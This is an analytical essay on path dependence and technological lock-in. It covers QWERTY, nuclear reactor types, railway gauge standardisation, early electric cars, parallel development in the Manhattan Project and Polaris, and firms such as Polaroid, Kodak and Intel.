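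David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted to buy the one that most typists knew, so each new typist or machine made QWERTY more attractive to the next learner or buyer. Meanwhile, changing the keys on a machine became cheaper, and retraining the growing number of typists became more expensive. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, although they had no mechanical reason to use it.

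This account contains a self-reinforcing mechanism, as the strict definition of path dependence requires. It is much less clear that a better keyboard lost. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which seemed to show that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how several major libraries failed to find the Navy's report before they got a copy from another organisation.

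The Navy reported that 14 typists who spent 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and gained 28% from a start of 29 words a minute. But the Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. People improve fast at the beginning, so averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half, which would put its true gain at around 50%. They also learned that Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's top expert on time and motion studies and had reportedly run the experiment himself. The Library of Congress (2023) still repeated a reported Dvorak gain of about 74% without mentioning these problems.

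Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a 1956 test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain on Dvorak the speed they had reached on QWERTY. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. The government kept QWERTY. However, the groups were small, and because the typists already knew QWERTY, the test measured whether switching was worthwhile rather than which keyboard a beginner should learn.

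Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and regard this as no clear advantage. Kay (2011) replied in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that in a competitive market even a 2.3% advantage should win unless something blocks it. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist needs 2,000 hours of typing to recover the time. That is about a year for a full-time typist and more than five years for someone who types for an hour a day. An employer might still hesitate to pay for retraining because, as David pointed out, a typist can take the skill to another firm. Beginners have no old skill to lose, but nearly all of them learn QWERTY because other keyboards use it. Any lock-in is therefore real but probably reduces typing speed by only a few per cent.

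Liebowitz and Margolis also deny that QWERTY won because it lacked competition. Popular histories emphasise an 1888 typing contest in Cincinnati, which Frank McGurrin won on a Remington, supposedly as the only touch typist of the day. Liebowitz and Margolis found many other contests in contemporary newspapers. McGurrin won a five-minute contest in August 1888 with 95.8 words a minute, and in February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that rival keyboards competed with QWERTY and could not surpass it. Their own figures fit that conclusion badly. The two tests may not have been comparable, but the Caligraph would probably have done better if speed had decided which keyboard won.

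Kay examined the claim that the QWERTY layout was an accident. On the 1873 machine, 44 typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. The keys connected to this circle in a zigzag between rows, so two letters side by side on the keyboard had another character between them in the circle. Kay judged the layout by the positions of the letters in the circle and found it about as good a solution to jamming as its designers could have reached with their resources. Kay's *QWERTY and the search for optimality* (2013) adds that one of the developers kept using the same secret principle to look for improvements after the launch. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) connects the design with its developers' intellectual property strategy.

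If Kay is right, chance had less to do with the layout than David supposed. This is consistent with the theory of Sydow and colleagues, in which a path can begin with a deliberate choice. In 2011 Kay still saw the evidence as supporting David and Arthur, because jamming was a temporary problem and the layout that solved it has outlasted typewriters.

### Light water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, presented light water as a technology that people consider inferior to its rivals but that dominates the market because of an early lead, which came from the US Navy.

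The US Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines, so it developed one cooled by pressurised water and another cooled by liquid sodium, and sent both to sea. The *Nautilus*, with the water-cooled reactor, sailed in 1955 and was a success. The *Seawolf*'s sodium system leaked, and the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled reactor after about two years. In 1957 the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a pressurised water reactor that grew out of a design for an aircraft carrier. Cowan argued that light-water reactors had become entrenched by the time other designs were ready for civilian customers.

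The naval lead cannot fully explain light water's victory. *Pressuring light water*, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, says that gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, when Britain and France were both building them. Like Cowan, it attributes light water's victory largely to factors outside the technology. One of them was price. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold several light water stations at fixed prices and lost money on them, hoping to earn it back on later orders. Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that the owner of a good technology can rescue it by subsidising its first users. Here the subsidy went to the technology with the most accumulated experience, whether or not it was the best.

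The alternatives to light water reactors had advantages in principle. Gas-cooled reactors run hotter, so they turn more of their heat into electricity. Heavy water reactors can use natural uranium and be refuelled without shutting down. In practice, gas-cooled reactors had a poorer record. Britain ordered an advanced gas-cooled station, Dungeness B, in 1965 but got no electricity from it until 1983, and it later chose a pressurised water reactor for Sizewell B. France dropped its own gas-cooled design for light water around the end of the 1960s. Canada stayed with heavy water, which worked well enough for it to sell some reactors abroad.

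None of this settles the question, because by then far more money and practice had gone into light water reactors. Britain's trouble with gas-cooled reactors may show that gas cooling was a bad idea, or only that Britain built too few stations of any one design to get good at it. The feedback that favoured light water more plausibly came from suppliers, regulators and trained operators, who had organised their work around one kind of reactor, so a utility that chose another would have had to do without them. Falling costs are a doubtful explanation, since American light water stations became much more expensive in the 1970s, partly because safety rules changed during construction.

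The Navy developed two reactor designs in parallel, rather than following a simple linear process, and chose between them after testing both at sea. It seems to have chosen well for submarines, but a power station on land does not need a compact reactor. Parallel development protected the Navy from a bad choice of submarine reactor, but it did not help later buyers who wanted reactors for use on land.

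### Railway gauge in North America

North American railways once used many track gauges and eliminated most of them within about thirty years, although the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches is hard to abandon. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000) traces this change line by line.

By the mid-1860s eastern North America had split into nine regions, each with a prevailing track gauge, and five different gauges were in use among them. The first line in a region usually took whatever gauge its engineer had used before, and later lines matched it so that they could exchange traffic. Some first choices were made for minor reasons. The promoters of one early Ohio railway reportedly liked the whistle of a locomotive left unsold in New Jersey after a cancelled order. They bought it and laid their track 4 feet 10 inches wide to fit, and most of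 the state's railways adopted the same gauge.

In the South, most of the pioneering lines used 4 feet 8½ inches, but they stayed small. According to Invention & Technology's *One Gauge*, an engineer named Allen preferred 5 feet for the Charleston & Hamburg line, and Charleston's merchants then promoted a route on that gauge to the Mississippi, which it reached in 1857. Other lines joined it, and by 1861 the South had more than 7,000 miles of 5-foot track. To check that a process like this could produce such a pattern of gauges, Puffert adapted Arthur's model so that each railway's choice depended on its neighbours' gauge instead of the most common gauge overall. In the simulations, regions usually standardised while the continent as a whole did not, and the pattern depended heavily on which lines came first.

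Some of the variety in track gauges was deliberate. The promoters of the Erie Railroad welcomed an unusual gauge because it would keep traffic from leaving their line, and North Carolina banned the 5-foot gauge to steer trade to its own ports.

These barriers became expensive once large amounts of Midwestern grain started to travel east by rail. Puffert measured the change with an index of how much of the continent's network a train could reach, from an average starting point, without meeting a different gauge. The index rose from 18% in 1865 to 42% in 1870 and 90% in 1890. Big companies brought about much of this change. When the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio whose gauge differed from that of its own route further east, it paid to remove the difference and also collected the benefit. Elsewhere one railway paid another, as when two American companies covered a substantial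 share of the cost of a third rail that Canada's Great Western laid, which linked their networks. Liebowitz and Margolis expect private bargains of this kind, though this one came decades after the gauges were adopted.

The largest single change of gauge came in the American South. Early on Monday, 31 May 1886, railways across the region stopped their trains, and over the next 36 hours their crews narrowed 13,000 miles of track from 5 feet to 4 feet 9 inches. The Pennsylvania Railroad used this gauge, which was half an inch wider than the standard but could still carry standard-gauge trains.

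The railways managed this partly by preparing. A blog post on the change, *The Days They Changed the Gauge*, explains that crews hammered in the inside spikes at the new width well beforehand and moved only one rail on the day. The change was also cheap. Puffert gives an estimate of $150 a mile for track and equipment together, or just under $2 million for 13,000 miles. In 1871 a railway in the Midwest had paid over $1,000 a mile to narrow its gauge from 6 feet, plus some $5,000 for each locomotive. The rest of the country had also already settled on its gauge, so nobody in the South had to guess which gauge would become standard.

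The southern railways were also used to acting together, because they ran a cartel of a kind that Congress outlawed four years after the conversion. They could agree on a date through their association, which included steamship companies, although they would have had good reason to convert without it. The conversion moved freight from steamships to railways on the same routes, but freight rates did not fall, so the railways seem to have kept most of the savings.

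The change of gauge was an escape from lock-in for the southern railways, because it gave their lines access to the national network, but it also completed the continent's path towards 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert reports that most railway engineers today would find a broader gauge slightly better, so the southern railways may have given up a gauge that was better in itself for one that was more useful because it connected them to other lines.

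### Electric and petrol cars

In 1900 petrol, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the American market, but by 1910 petrol dominated. A common explanation is that electric cars were worse. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) tested this explanation in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, using data on more than 36,000 passenger car models that American makers produced between 1895 and 1942.

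Taalbi and Nielsen wrote in a summary for Scientific American that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to what they could do. Electric cars were light and small, and in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. On this account, the lack of an electricity supply in most places held them back when makers and buyers were choosing between the two. Taalbi and Nielsen estimated the effect of infrastructure separately from price and performance, then the effect of an earlier grid on the market. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary on the study, reports that with a grid 20 years earlier, electric cars might have taken 68% to 79% of the market, and carbon dioxide emissions per car could have been 60% lower.

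This is a better test than a single story, because the data include the models that failed as well as the ones that sold. The estimate still needs caution. Its range of 68% to 79% can only reflect uncertainty within the model. Cities with early electricity also had paved streets and short journeys, both of which suit an electric car, so it is hard to separate the effect of electricity from the effects of streets and distances. A list of models is also better evidence of what makers offered than of what people bought. Finally, a grid in the 1890s would have changed America in ways that an equation for cars cannot capture.

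Even if the estimate is right, a late grid is an outside condition, not a self-reinforcing mechanism. The case for path dependence rests on what happened afterwards, when petrol cars brought filling stations, mechanics and mass production, all of which made the next petrol car more attractive. By 1940 most American homes had electricity, but the electric car had almost disappeared. If the lack of a grid had been the only obstacle, electric cars should have come back once the grid arrived. Buyers in 1905 did not choose foolishly, because they could not have known how fast the grid would grow and had no reason to think about carbon dioxide. In Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme, this would therefore be second-degree path dependence at most.

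### Why the South could change

| Case | Was there a better option? | Who would have paid to switch? | Could one body coordinate a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Perhaps, by a few per cent | Typists, or employers who might then lose them | No |
| Light water reactors | Unknown | Makers, utilities and regulators | Within one country, as in France |
| Southern railway gauge | Yes, because the rest of the network used it | The railways, which also gained the traffic | Yes, the railways' association |
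| Petrol cars | Possibly, with an earlier grid | Drivers, car makers and electricity companies | No |

In the southern case, the railways both paid for the change and benefited from it, because they owned the track and most of the trains and gained the extra traffic. An employer who retrained a typist in 1950, by contrast, might have paid for a gain that went to the typist's next employer. The hospital doctors in Ercole's model have the same problem.

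The southern railways and the French nuclear programme both made a coordinated change to the option that most others already used. Changing in that direction is easier because the suppliers, connections and trained people already exist. Nobody in these four cases led a whole industry away from the common standard to a better one with few users. The 1886 gauge change therefore offers some encouragement to an organisation that wants to replace an ageing system with the one its partners use, but much less to one that wants to be the first to leave a shared system.

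### Cases chosen by their outcome

Historians of lock-in usually start with a technology that looks stuck and then search for the reason. This is a sensible way to learn how lock-in might work, but it is a poor way to learn how often it happens or whether self-reinforcement causes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 industries have strong feedback and 100 have none, and that 10 in each group end up with an inferior technology. Feedback then makes no difference to how often industries get stuck, but a historian who studies the 10 stuck industries that have feedback will find it every time and may call it the cause. Few people write about the 90 industries that had feedback and did not get stuck, which are the evidence against that conclusion.

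David acknowledged that his story was only an illustration and "does not establish how much of the world works this way". Liebowitz and Margolis are less careful. They list technologies that were replaced, such as mainframes by personal computers and DOS by Windows, but they picked these cases because a replacement happened, so their list has the same selection problem in reverse. Puffert and the two car researchers reduce the problem by covering every line or model they could, including the ones that lost, but they too chose industries already known for their outcomes.

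The second weakness is that nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. This matters more for some technologies than for others. Researchers could test whether Dvorak is faster than QWERTY by teaching the two layouts to a few hundred beginners chosen at random, so it is odd that the argument has long depended on tests of ten or twenty typists. Countries that kept other reactor designs for a while provide a partial comparison, but for cars the alternative can only be calculated.

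When a technology improves with use, even a direct comparison with its rival can be misleading. A historian who tested both technologies in Arthur's payoff table after everyone had adopted A would conclude that the market had chosen the better one, because nobody would have used B enough to improve it. It is just as easy to overrate a losing technology that was never built, because its practical faults never showed up. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, complained in 1953 that reactors on paper are always simple, small and cheap, while the ones under construction are late and expensive.

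## The Manhattan Project, Polaris and the spread of phased planning

Writers on project management often trace linear development to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Polaris, which gave the US Navy its first ballistic missile for submarines. *Lost Roots* (Lenfle and Loch, 2010) argues that this history is wrong. On its account, the famous early projects ran trials in parallel and changed course as they learned, and the phased plan with gates became the standard only in the 1960s. If so, the project management profession chose linear development and could have chosen differently.

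### Several routes at once

Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reconstructs the Manhattan Project as a development process. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in 1942, when much of the knowledge it needed did not exist. That October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material each bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50%, but they told him their estimates were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

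A linear plan starts from fixed requirements, but Groves had none he could count on to stay fixed. The project therefore worked on two materials at once, uranium and plutonium, both very hard to produce. For uranium, scientists had identified seven ways of separating the useful part. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that anyone who dropped a method early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project took two of the methods forward to full-sized plants.

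The laboratory at Los Alamos, under Robert Oppenheimer, also worked on several bomb designs at once. Most of its effort went into a "gun" design, which drew on years of experience with ordinary weapons and which the scientists expected to work with either uranium or plutonium. Oppenheimer and Groves thought plutonium too poorly understood to rely on one design, so a small group worked on a back-up called implosion. A still smaller group studied a third design that nobody expected to be ready during the war.

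Groves also overlapped the steps that a linear process keeps separate. The project skipped the pilot stage and built full-sized plants while the research behind them continued. The Navy's frigate programme similarly started construction before finishing the design, but unlike the Navy, Groves had other routes to fall back on.

### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944 neither uranium plant was producing what the bomb designers needed. In April, Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium, which behaved differently from the tiny samples scientists had studied before. By July they were sure the gun design would not work with it. The project now had no design for a plutonium bomb and too little enriched uranium for the gun design.

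Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks and moved most of its people to implosion. He could do this quickly because the back-up group already had important results, and because the uranium gun design had become routine engineering, which freed people for other work. Some scientists still doubted that implosion was possible, and the laboratory might have misread the new plutonium measurements, so Oppenheimer stopped the plutonium gun work in a way that let the laboratory resume it within the next month and lose no more than a month. The team probably froze the implosion design at the end of February 1945 and tested it successfully in July. In August the United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

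Saving the uranium route depended more on luck. The project had rejected a third separation method at the start, but the physicist Philip Abelson had gone on developing it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it for a first, partial separation and passing the product on to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The managers then stopped treating the methods as competitors and ran them one after another, which Lenfle thinks very probably saved the uranium route.

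Nelson and most later writers on parallel development describe a sponsor who starts with a fixed list of options and picks the best one after some tests. Lenfle points out that managers can also move people between options, combine options, or add one late. Whether they can combine options depends on the technology. The uranium plants all enriched uranium, to different degrees, so one plant's output could feed another, but nobody could have merged the two bomb designs.

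The episode also complicates arguments about waste. The method that helped in 1944 was available only because another part of the government had kept funding work that the project had turned down. An administrator trying to avoid duplication would probably have cancelled that work.

### What the duplication cost

Lenfle puts no dollar figure on the duplication, but the largest item was clearly the plutonium programme, which began as a back-up for uranium and needed its own reactors and chemical plants. The historians he quotes call it the most notable and costly example of multiple approaches. The implosion group, which saved this investment, was the project's cheapest back-up and had only a small team until the crisis.

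It is harder to say whether the plutonium programme was worth its cost. The uranium route produced a bomb at almost the same time, so the project might have managed without plutonium, but nobody could have known that in 1942, or even in the spring of 1944. RAND's economists later concluded that the benefit of extra parallel trials falls quickly beyond three or four.

Keeping several routes open also made the project hard to run. Responsibilities at Los Alamos could change overnight, and someone had to understand every route well enough to shift people between them. Lenfle considers strong central management necessary for this way of working.

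### Polaris and the forecast that held

Polaris also began as a second path. By the end of 1954 the Eisenhower administration had limited ballistic missile work to four programmes, a primary and a back-up design for each of two ranges. Watson writes in *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development* that the Navy missed the chance to lead any of them and had to join the Army's liquid-fuelled Jupiter programme. In March 1956 the Defense Department approved a parallel solid-fuel programme for the Navy, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The first solid-fuel design was so big that a large submarine could have carried only four missiles.

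At a summer study in 1956, the physicist Edward Teller predicted that much lighter warheads would be available by the end of the decade, and a government study in September broadly supported his prediction. Relying on this forecast, the Navy got permission in December to leave Jupiter and build a smaller missile for a warhead that did not yet exist. Early in 1957, a steering group set the main requirements of sixteen missiles per submarine, a range of 1,500 nautical miles and entry into service in 1965.

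The Polaris programme looks like linear anticipation, and it worked, partly because the Navy was willing to change the requirements. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Navy accepted an interim missile with a range of 1,200 miles in return for an earlier date. Klein, who complained about developers who insist on an exact balance of qualities, would have approved of this trade. The Navy had no time to design a new submarine, so it took three attack submarines that were under construction, cut them in half and inserted a section for the missiles. The first underwater launches took place in July 1960.

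*When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) argues that Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project explored several solutions, because the structure of the available knowledge differed, although writers usually call both projects radical innovations. Watson's history fits this explanation. The Polaris managers could divide the system into propulsion, guidance, warhead and submarine, and give each team a difficult but definite target. In October 1942, by contrast, Groves did not know how much material his plants should make.

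Polaris still ran into problems that no plan had covered. One of the greatest technical obstacles was that a submarine loses track of its exact position on a long patrol. Scientists at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory realised while studying Sputnik's radio signal that satellites could help ships find their position. The steering group could hardly have planned for this in early 1957, before Sputnik was launched.

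Polaris only partly supports Lenfle and Loch's 2010 argument against phased control, which uses the early missile projects as evidence. Polaris had a back-up fuel, an interim missile and a good deal of improvisation, but it was much closer to an ordinary planned project than the Manhattan Project was.

### PERT's reputation

The best-known product of Polaris, apart from the missile, was a planning method. Chao (2026), in *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*, describes how the Navy's Special Projects Office and its contractors created the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, to plan and control the work. Planners draw every task as part of a network, showing which tasks must wait for others, and estimate the time for each as

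(shortest + 4 × likeliest + longest) / 6

A task that could take as little as 4 weeks, will probably take 6 and could take as long as 14 counts as 7 weeks. The longest chain of tasks through the network then gives the expected finishing date.

PERT allows for uncertainty about how long a task will take, but planners have to list the tasks first. A PERT chart drawn for the plutonium gun in 1943 could have shown that testing might run late, but not that the laboratory would drop the gun and need a different design.

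PERT probably did little for Polaris. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky studied the programme for a book published in 1972, and Laufer (2014) quotes his conclusion that the management system worked because outsiders believed in it: "It mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed." The computers and coloured charts kept auditors away and helped to win money. Laufer also quotes two later scholars, Davies and Hobday, who say that the Navy did not use PERT to build Polaris. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, argues that Sapolsky's study deserves more credit than it has received. If Sapolsky was right, other organisations copied a method that had contributed little to Polaris's success.

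### How phased planning became the norm

Lenfle and Loch trace the change to Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and brought the armed services under tighter central control. The Defense Department and NASA made phased planning the norm for their projects through their codes and practices. Academic writing followed, and the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body founded in 1969, made it the standard that a generation of project managers learned.

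Lenfle and Loch say that project management ended up in an "order taker niche", where project managers carry out fairly familiar engineering for someone who has already decided what to build. Lenfle finds that the older approach, parallel development, disappeared from the project management literature in the late 1960s, and that the scholars who revived it decades later did not refer to RAND's work. When Lenfle and Loch tell experienced project managers in their seminars how the Manhattan Project really worked, the managers react with distaste.

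*Rethinking project management*, an article in PMI's own library, also begins with Cold War weapons and ends with NASA's Apollo programme, but treats the theory as growing out of those projects. Project Production Institute's *Stage Gate* puts the modern origin of gates in large mechanical and chemical engineering projects of the 1940s, and reports that cost engineers had recognised their growing use by 1958. McNamara therefore gave an existing method the backing of the country's largest customer for new technology.

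He also had good reasons. Weapons regularly cost far more than their sponsors had promised, and the services competed to build similar ones. The Air Force and the Army each had an intermediate-range missile, and then the Navy got Polaris. Polaris received emergency priority for funds in January 1958, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*. Watson writes that its rise to top priority led the Navy to cancel a jet seaplane and two other missiles. An official who had to pay for all this could reasonably want a point at which to say no. Scherer's guess that optimistic estimates and changes of plan caused most overruns also supports the reformers, because a gate can catch those problems and an extra prototype often cannot.

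Groves ran his routes in parallel so that he could compare them and move people from one to another. When rival services duplicate each other's work, nobody is in a position to do either, though both kinds of duplication look the same in a budget. The reformers could in principle have kept the parallel designs and put someone in charge of choosing between them.

### Are the famous projects a fair guide?

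The Manhattan Project had almost unlimited resources and the full support of the president. Lenfle does not think this limits his findings, since the money let managers try many strategies, which makes the project useful for studying them. But this does not show that other organisations can afford parallel work. Lenfle thinks that with more time the managers would probably have done more basic research before starting development, and Nelson recommended doing so when time matters less. On this view, parallel development is mainly a way to save time. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, concede that some successes of the period may not be repeatable, because huge projects then served national priorities and had fewer interested parties to satisfy. The objection that other organisations lack the budget is strong for a second set of factories, but much weaker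 for a small team like the one working on implosion.

Another problem is that textbooks leave out projects that failed and vanished. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) examines this bias. Suppose a cautious practice always earns 50, while a risky one earns 100 half the time and otherwise destroys the organisation. Both average 50, but anyone who looks only at survivors sees 100 against 50. Denrell found that samples of survivors make uninformed practices and those that concentrate resources look better than they are, and informed and diversified ones look worse. So the effect on lessons from the Manhattan Project depends on the lesson. Skipping the pilot plants was a gamble that would have looked unwise if it had failed. Keeping a second design was diversification, which the bias tends to make look worse than it is.

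The staff may also have been exceptional. Naval History and Heritage Command's *High Velocity Outcomes* credits the success of the early Cold War missile programmes to their people, including some of the country's best civilian scientists. The Manhattan Project employed several Nobel Prize winners. Two projects are too few to separate the effect of talent from that of method.

### Was the spread path dependent?

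The first question in Sydow and colleagues' test is whether organisations were unable to pursue a better alternative. For many projects, phased planning may well be the better approach. *Why the Stage-Gate Process Is the Best Tool Executives Can Use*, a practitioner's guide to capital projects, calls it "the only approach that has ever been shown to work long term". Lenfle and Loch object only to its use on novel and uncertain projects. The UK government's standard requires every project to have a life cycle with gates, and its guidance says that riskier or more complex work generally needs more phases. That advice looks questionable for novel and uncertain projects, because gates limit what a sponsor can lose but adding more of them does not produce a second design.

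Any lock-in to phased planning, however, still leaves organisations a fairly wide choice of methods. Loch and Si (2023), in *Moving Beyond Stage-Gate Project Management*, describe new approaches at BMW and Air France, some of which return to the iteration and experiment of the Manhattan and Polaris projects. PMI itself has published *The Practice of Project Management in Product Development* (2016), which takes up Lenfle and Loch's criticism. *Critical success factors in project management methodology fit*, another paper in its library, treats linear and agile methods as two options to match to the project.

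The second part of the test is whether there is a self-reinforcing mechanism, and a plausible one exists here. Employers want managers trained in the standard method, and managers want to learn the method that employers use, much as typists and offices settled on QWERTY. Contractors who work for several customers save effort if all of them use the same phases. The parallel approach, meanwhile, had few users to improve or teach it. But in Lenfle and Loch's history, phased planning spread largely through authority. A government department can impose a method on its suppliers and keep it in place for decades without any feedback, by never repealing the rule.

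The last step is to identify the event that started the process. The McNamara reforms are the obvious candidate, but they would matter less if organisations were already moving to gates for their own reasons. It would help to know whether industries and countries that never depended on Pentagon contracts took up phased planning more slowly. If they adopted it just as fast, the method probably spread because it suited most of their projects. The chemical engineers of the 1940s are a small piece of evidence for that.

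## Case studies of firms that stayed on a path and firms that left it

It is hard to find out why each of the thousands of organisations that adopted phased planning did so. A single firm is easier to study because researchers can interview its decision-makers and read what they wrote at the time. Most of the well-known studies are of firms that faced a new technology while still making good profits from an old one.

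### Polaroid's digital camera

Polaroid sold its instant cameras, which print a photograph within minutes, at or below cost and made its money on the film. Under this model, sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to Davies in *Polaroid*, a set of lecture notes for engineers at MIT.

Polaroid took an early interest in digital photography, setting up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. By 1989, more than 40% of its research spending went on digital imaging. By 1993 it had a working prototype of a consumer digital camera, arguably the first of its kind, with a resolution of about a million pixels. (A museum of digital cameras dates the prototype to 1992.) Polaroid did not launch the camera until 1996, priced at $3,000 to $5,000.

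Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, used Polaroid to study how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt. Gavetti later retold the story in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. Senior managers believed that new technology creates its own markets, so they paid generously for digital research. They also believed that all the money in photography is in film, paper and chemicals. The digital group's first big project, a camera that would print its own pictures, suited both beliefs, but the technology was not ready. The group then turned to a digital camera without a printer, which left Polaroid with no film to sell. Senior managers resisted, and the group had to work on a digital X-ray machine instead, which flopped. Digital imaging had lost between $120 million and $130 million by 1997, when established products still brought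 in more than 90% of revenue. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001.

Managers' belief in the model plausibly reinforced itself. Every camera sold led to years of film sales, and every good year gave managers another reason to believe in the model. After decades of this, they found the belief very hard to question by the time they needed to.

Polaroid's development process is less clearly to blame. The company tended to do long research before developing a product, with little market research at any stage. The SX-70 camera of 1972 took eight and a half years and $500 million. But the same process produced a working prototype of the digital camera early. The obstacle was reviewers who judged the prototype by how much film it would sell.

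### Kodak and the question of a better alternative

Kodak's history gives some reason to doubt that selling digital cameras would have saved Polaroid. Kodak also depended on film, but it went much further into digital photography. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova (2023) examined half a century of organisational charts, speeches, technical reports and financial filings, and found limited evidence of inertia. Kodak invested heavily in research, brought several digital products to market, bought firms with promising technology and, from the 1980s, gave digital work its own business units. In the mid-2000s it had the largest share of the American digital camera market, but it still went bankrupt in 2012.

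Digital cameras were a hard business, with many competitors and nothing to sell after the camera itself, and phones then replaced most of them. Polaroid's senior managers were therefore at least partly right about which products would make money. Their beliefs explain well why a prototype sat unsold for three years, but explain the bankruptcy less well.

Lock-in requires a better option that the organisation cannot take. If no way of selling photography would have replaced the profits from film, Polaroid and Kodak had lost their market, and being more flexible about cameras would not have brought it back. A better option may have existed outside photography. Their Japanese rival Fujifilm used its knowledge of film to make other products, including coatings for liquid-crystal screens, and survived. But Kodak had also tried to diversify, putting billions of dollars into copiers and medicines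 between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the difference lay in which new businesses each firm picked and how well it ran them.

### A German book club

Bertelsmann, a German media company, started a book club in 1950. Members agreed to buy books regularly and paid less than they would in a shop. The club had millions of members at its peak, then shrank for years. In 2014 Bertelsmann announced that it would close the club. Schreyögg, Sydow and Jan Philipp Holtmann presented the club in 2011 as a case of organisational path dependence.

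At least two of the four mechanisms in Sydow and colleagues' theory fit how such a book club works. Staff get better with practice at recruiting members and choosing a short list of titles that will please most of them, which is a learning effect. The catalogue, the duty to buy and the club's own shops each make the others more useful, which is a complementarity effect. Size also helps, since more members mean larger print runs and cheaper books, which attract more members.

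Online bookshops then offered almost any title with no obligation to buy. The club could easily open a website, but its low prices depended on the short list and regular purchases that readers could now avoid. If it had dropped both, it would have become an ordinary bookshop with far stronger competitors.

As with film, it is hard to say what Bertelsmann should have done instead. A parent company may sensibly keep a shrinking club open while loyal members cover its costs, so the long decline does not by itself show lock-in.

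### How Intel left memory chips

Intel is the standard example of a firm that left its path. In 1970 it introduced the first commercially successful dynamic random-access memory, a chip that holds the data a computer is working on. The company grew on memory chips, and its sales rose from $4.2 million in 1970 to $854.6 million in 1980. Andrew Grove, who later ran Intel, recalled in a memoir quoted by the business website Commoncog that "Intel still stood for memories; conversely, memories meant (usually) Intel."

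By then Japanese firms were making better memory chips more cheaply. Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, a history of Intel's factories, reports that in 1986 about 75% of the chips made in Japan were usable, against about 60% in America. Intel's figure had often been between 10 and 20% in the 1970s, when it could charge so much for new designs that waste hardly mattered. Intel's share of the memory market fell to 2 or 3%.

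Intel also made microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, and in the 1980s the personal computer created a fast-growing demand for them. The same factories made both kinds of chip. According to Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who studied Intel from the inside, the company's rule was to give factory capacity first to the product that earned the highest margin per wafer, the slice of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.

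Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory can process 1,000 wafers a week. A wafer of microprocessors earns $500 above its cost and a wafer of memory chips earns $300. If customers want 400 wafers' worth of microprocessors, the rule gives them 400 and leaves 600 for memory. When demand for microprocessors grows to 700, memory gets 300. The factory has halved its memory output, though nobody has decided to leave the memory business. Engineers also get less practice at the lower output, so the cost of each memory wafer rises and its margin falls, perhaps to $200. This weakens the case for memory the next time microprocessors need more capacity. Intel had built its position in memory through this learning effect, and the loss of practice as output fell helped to weaken that position.

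Burgelman (1994) argued that the middle managers who applied the rule had in effect decided in 1983 and 1984 to leave memory. Burgelman's teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005) describes top managers as still undecided at the end of 1984. According to a Stanford GSB (1996) article on a paper by Burgelman and Grove, some of the first warnings had come from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had laughed at them.

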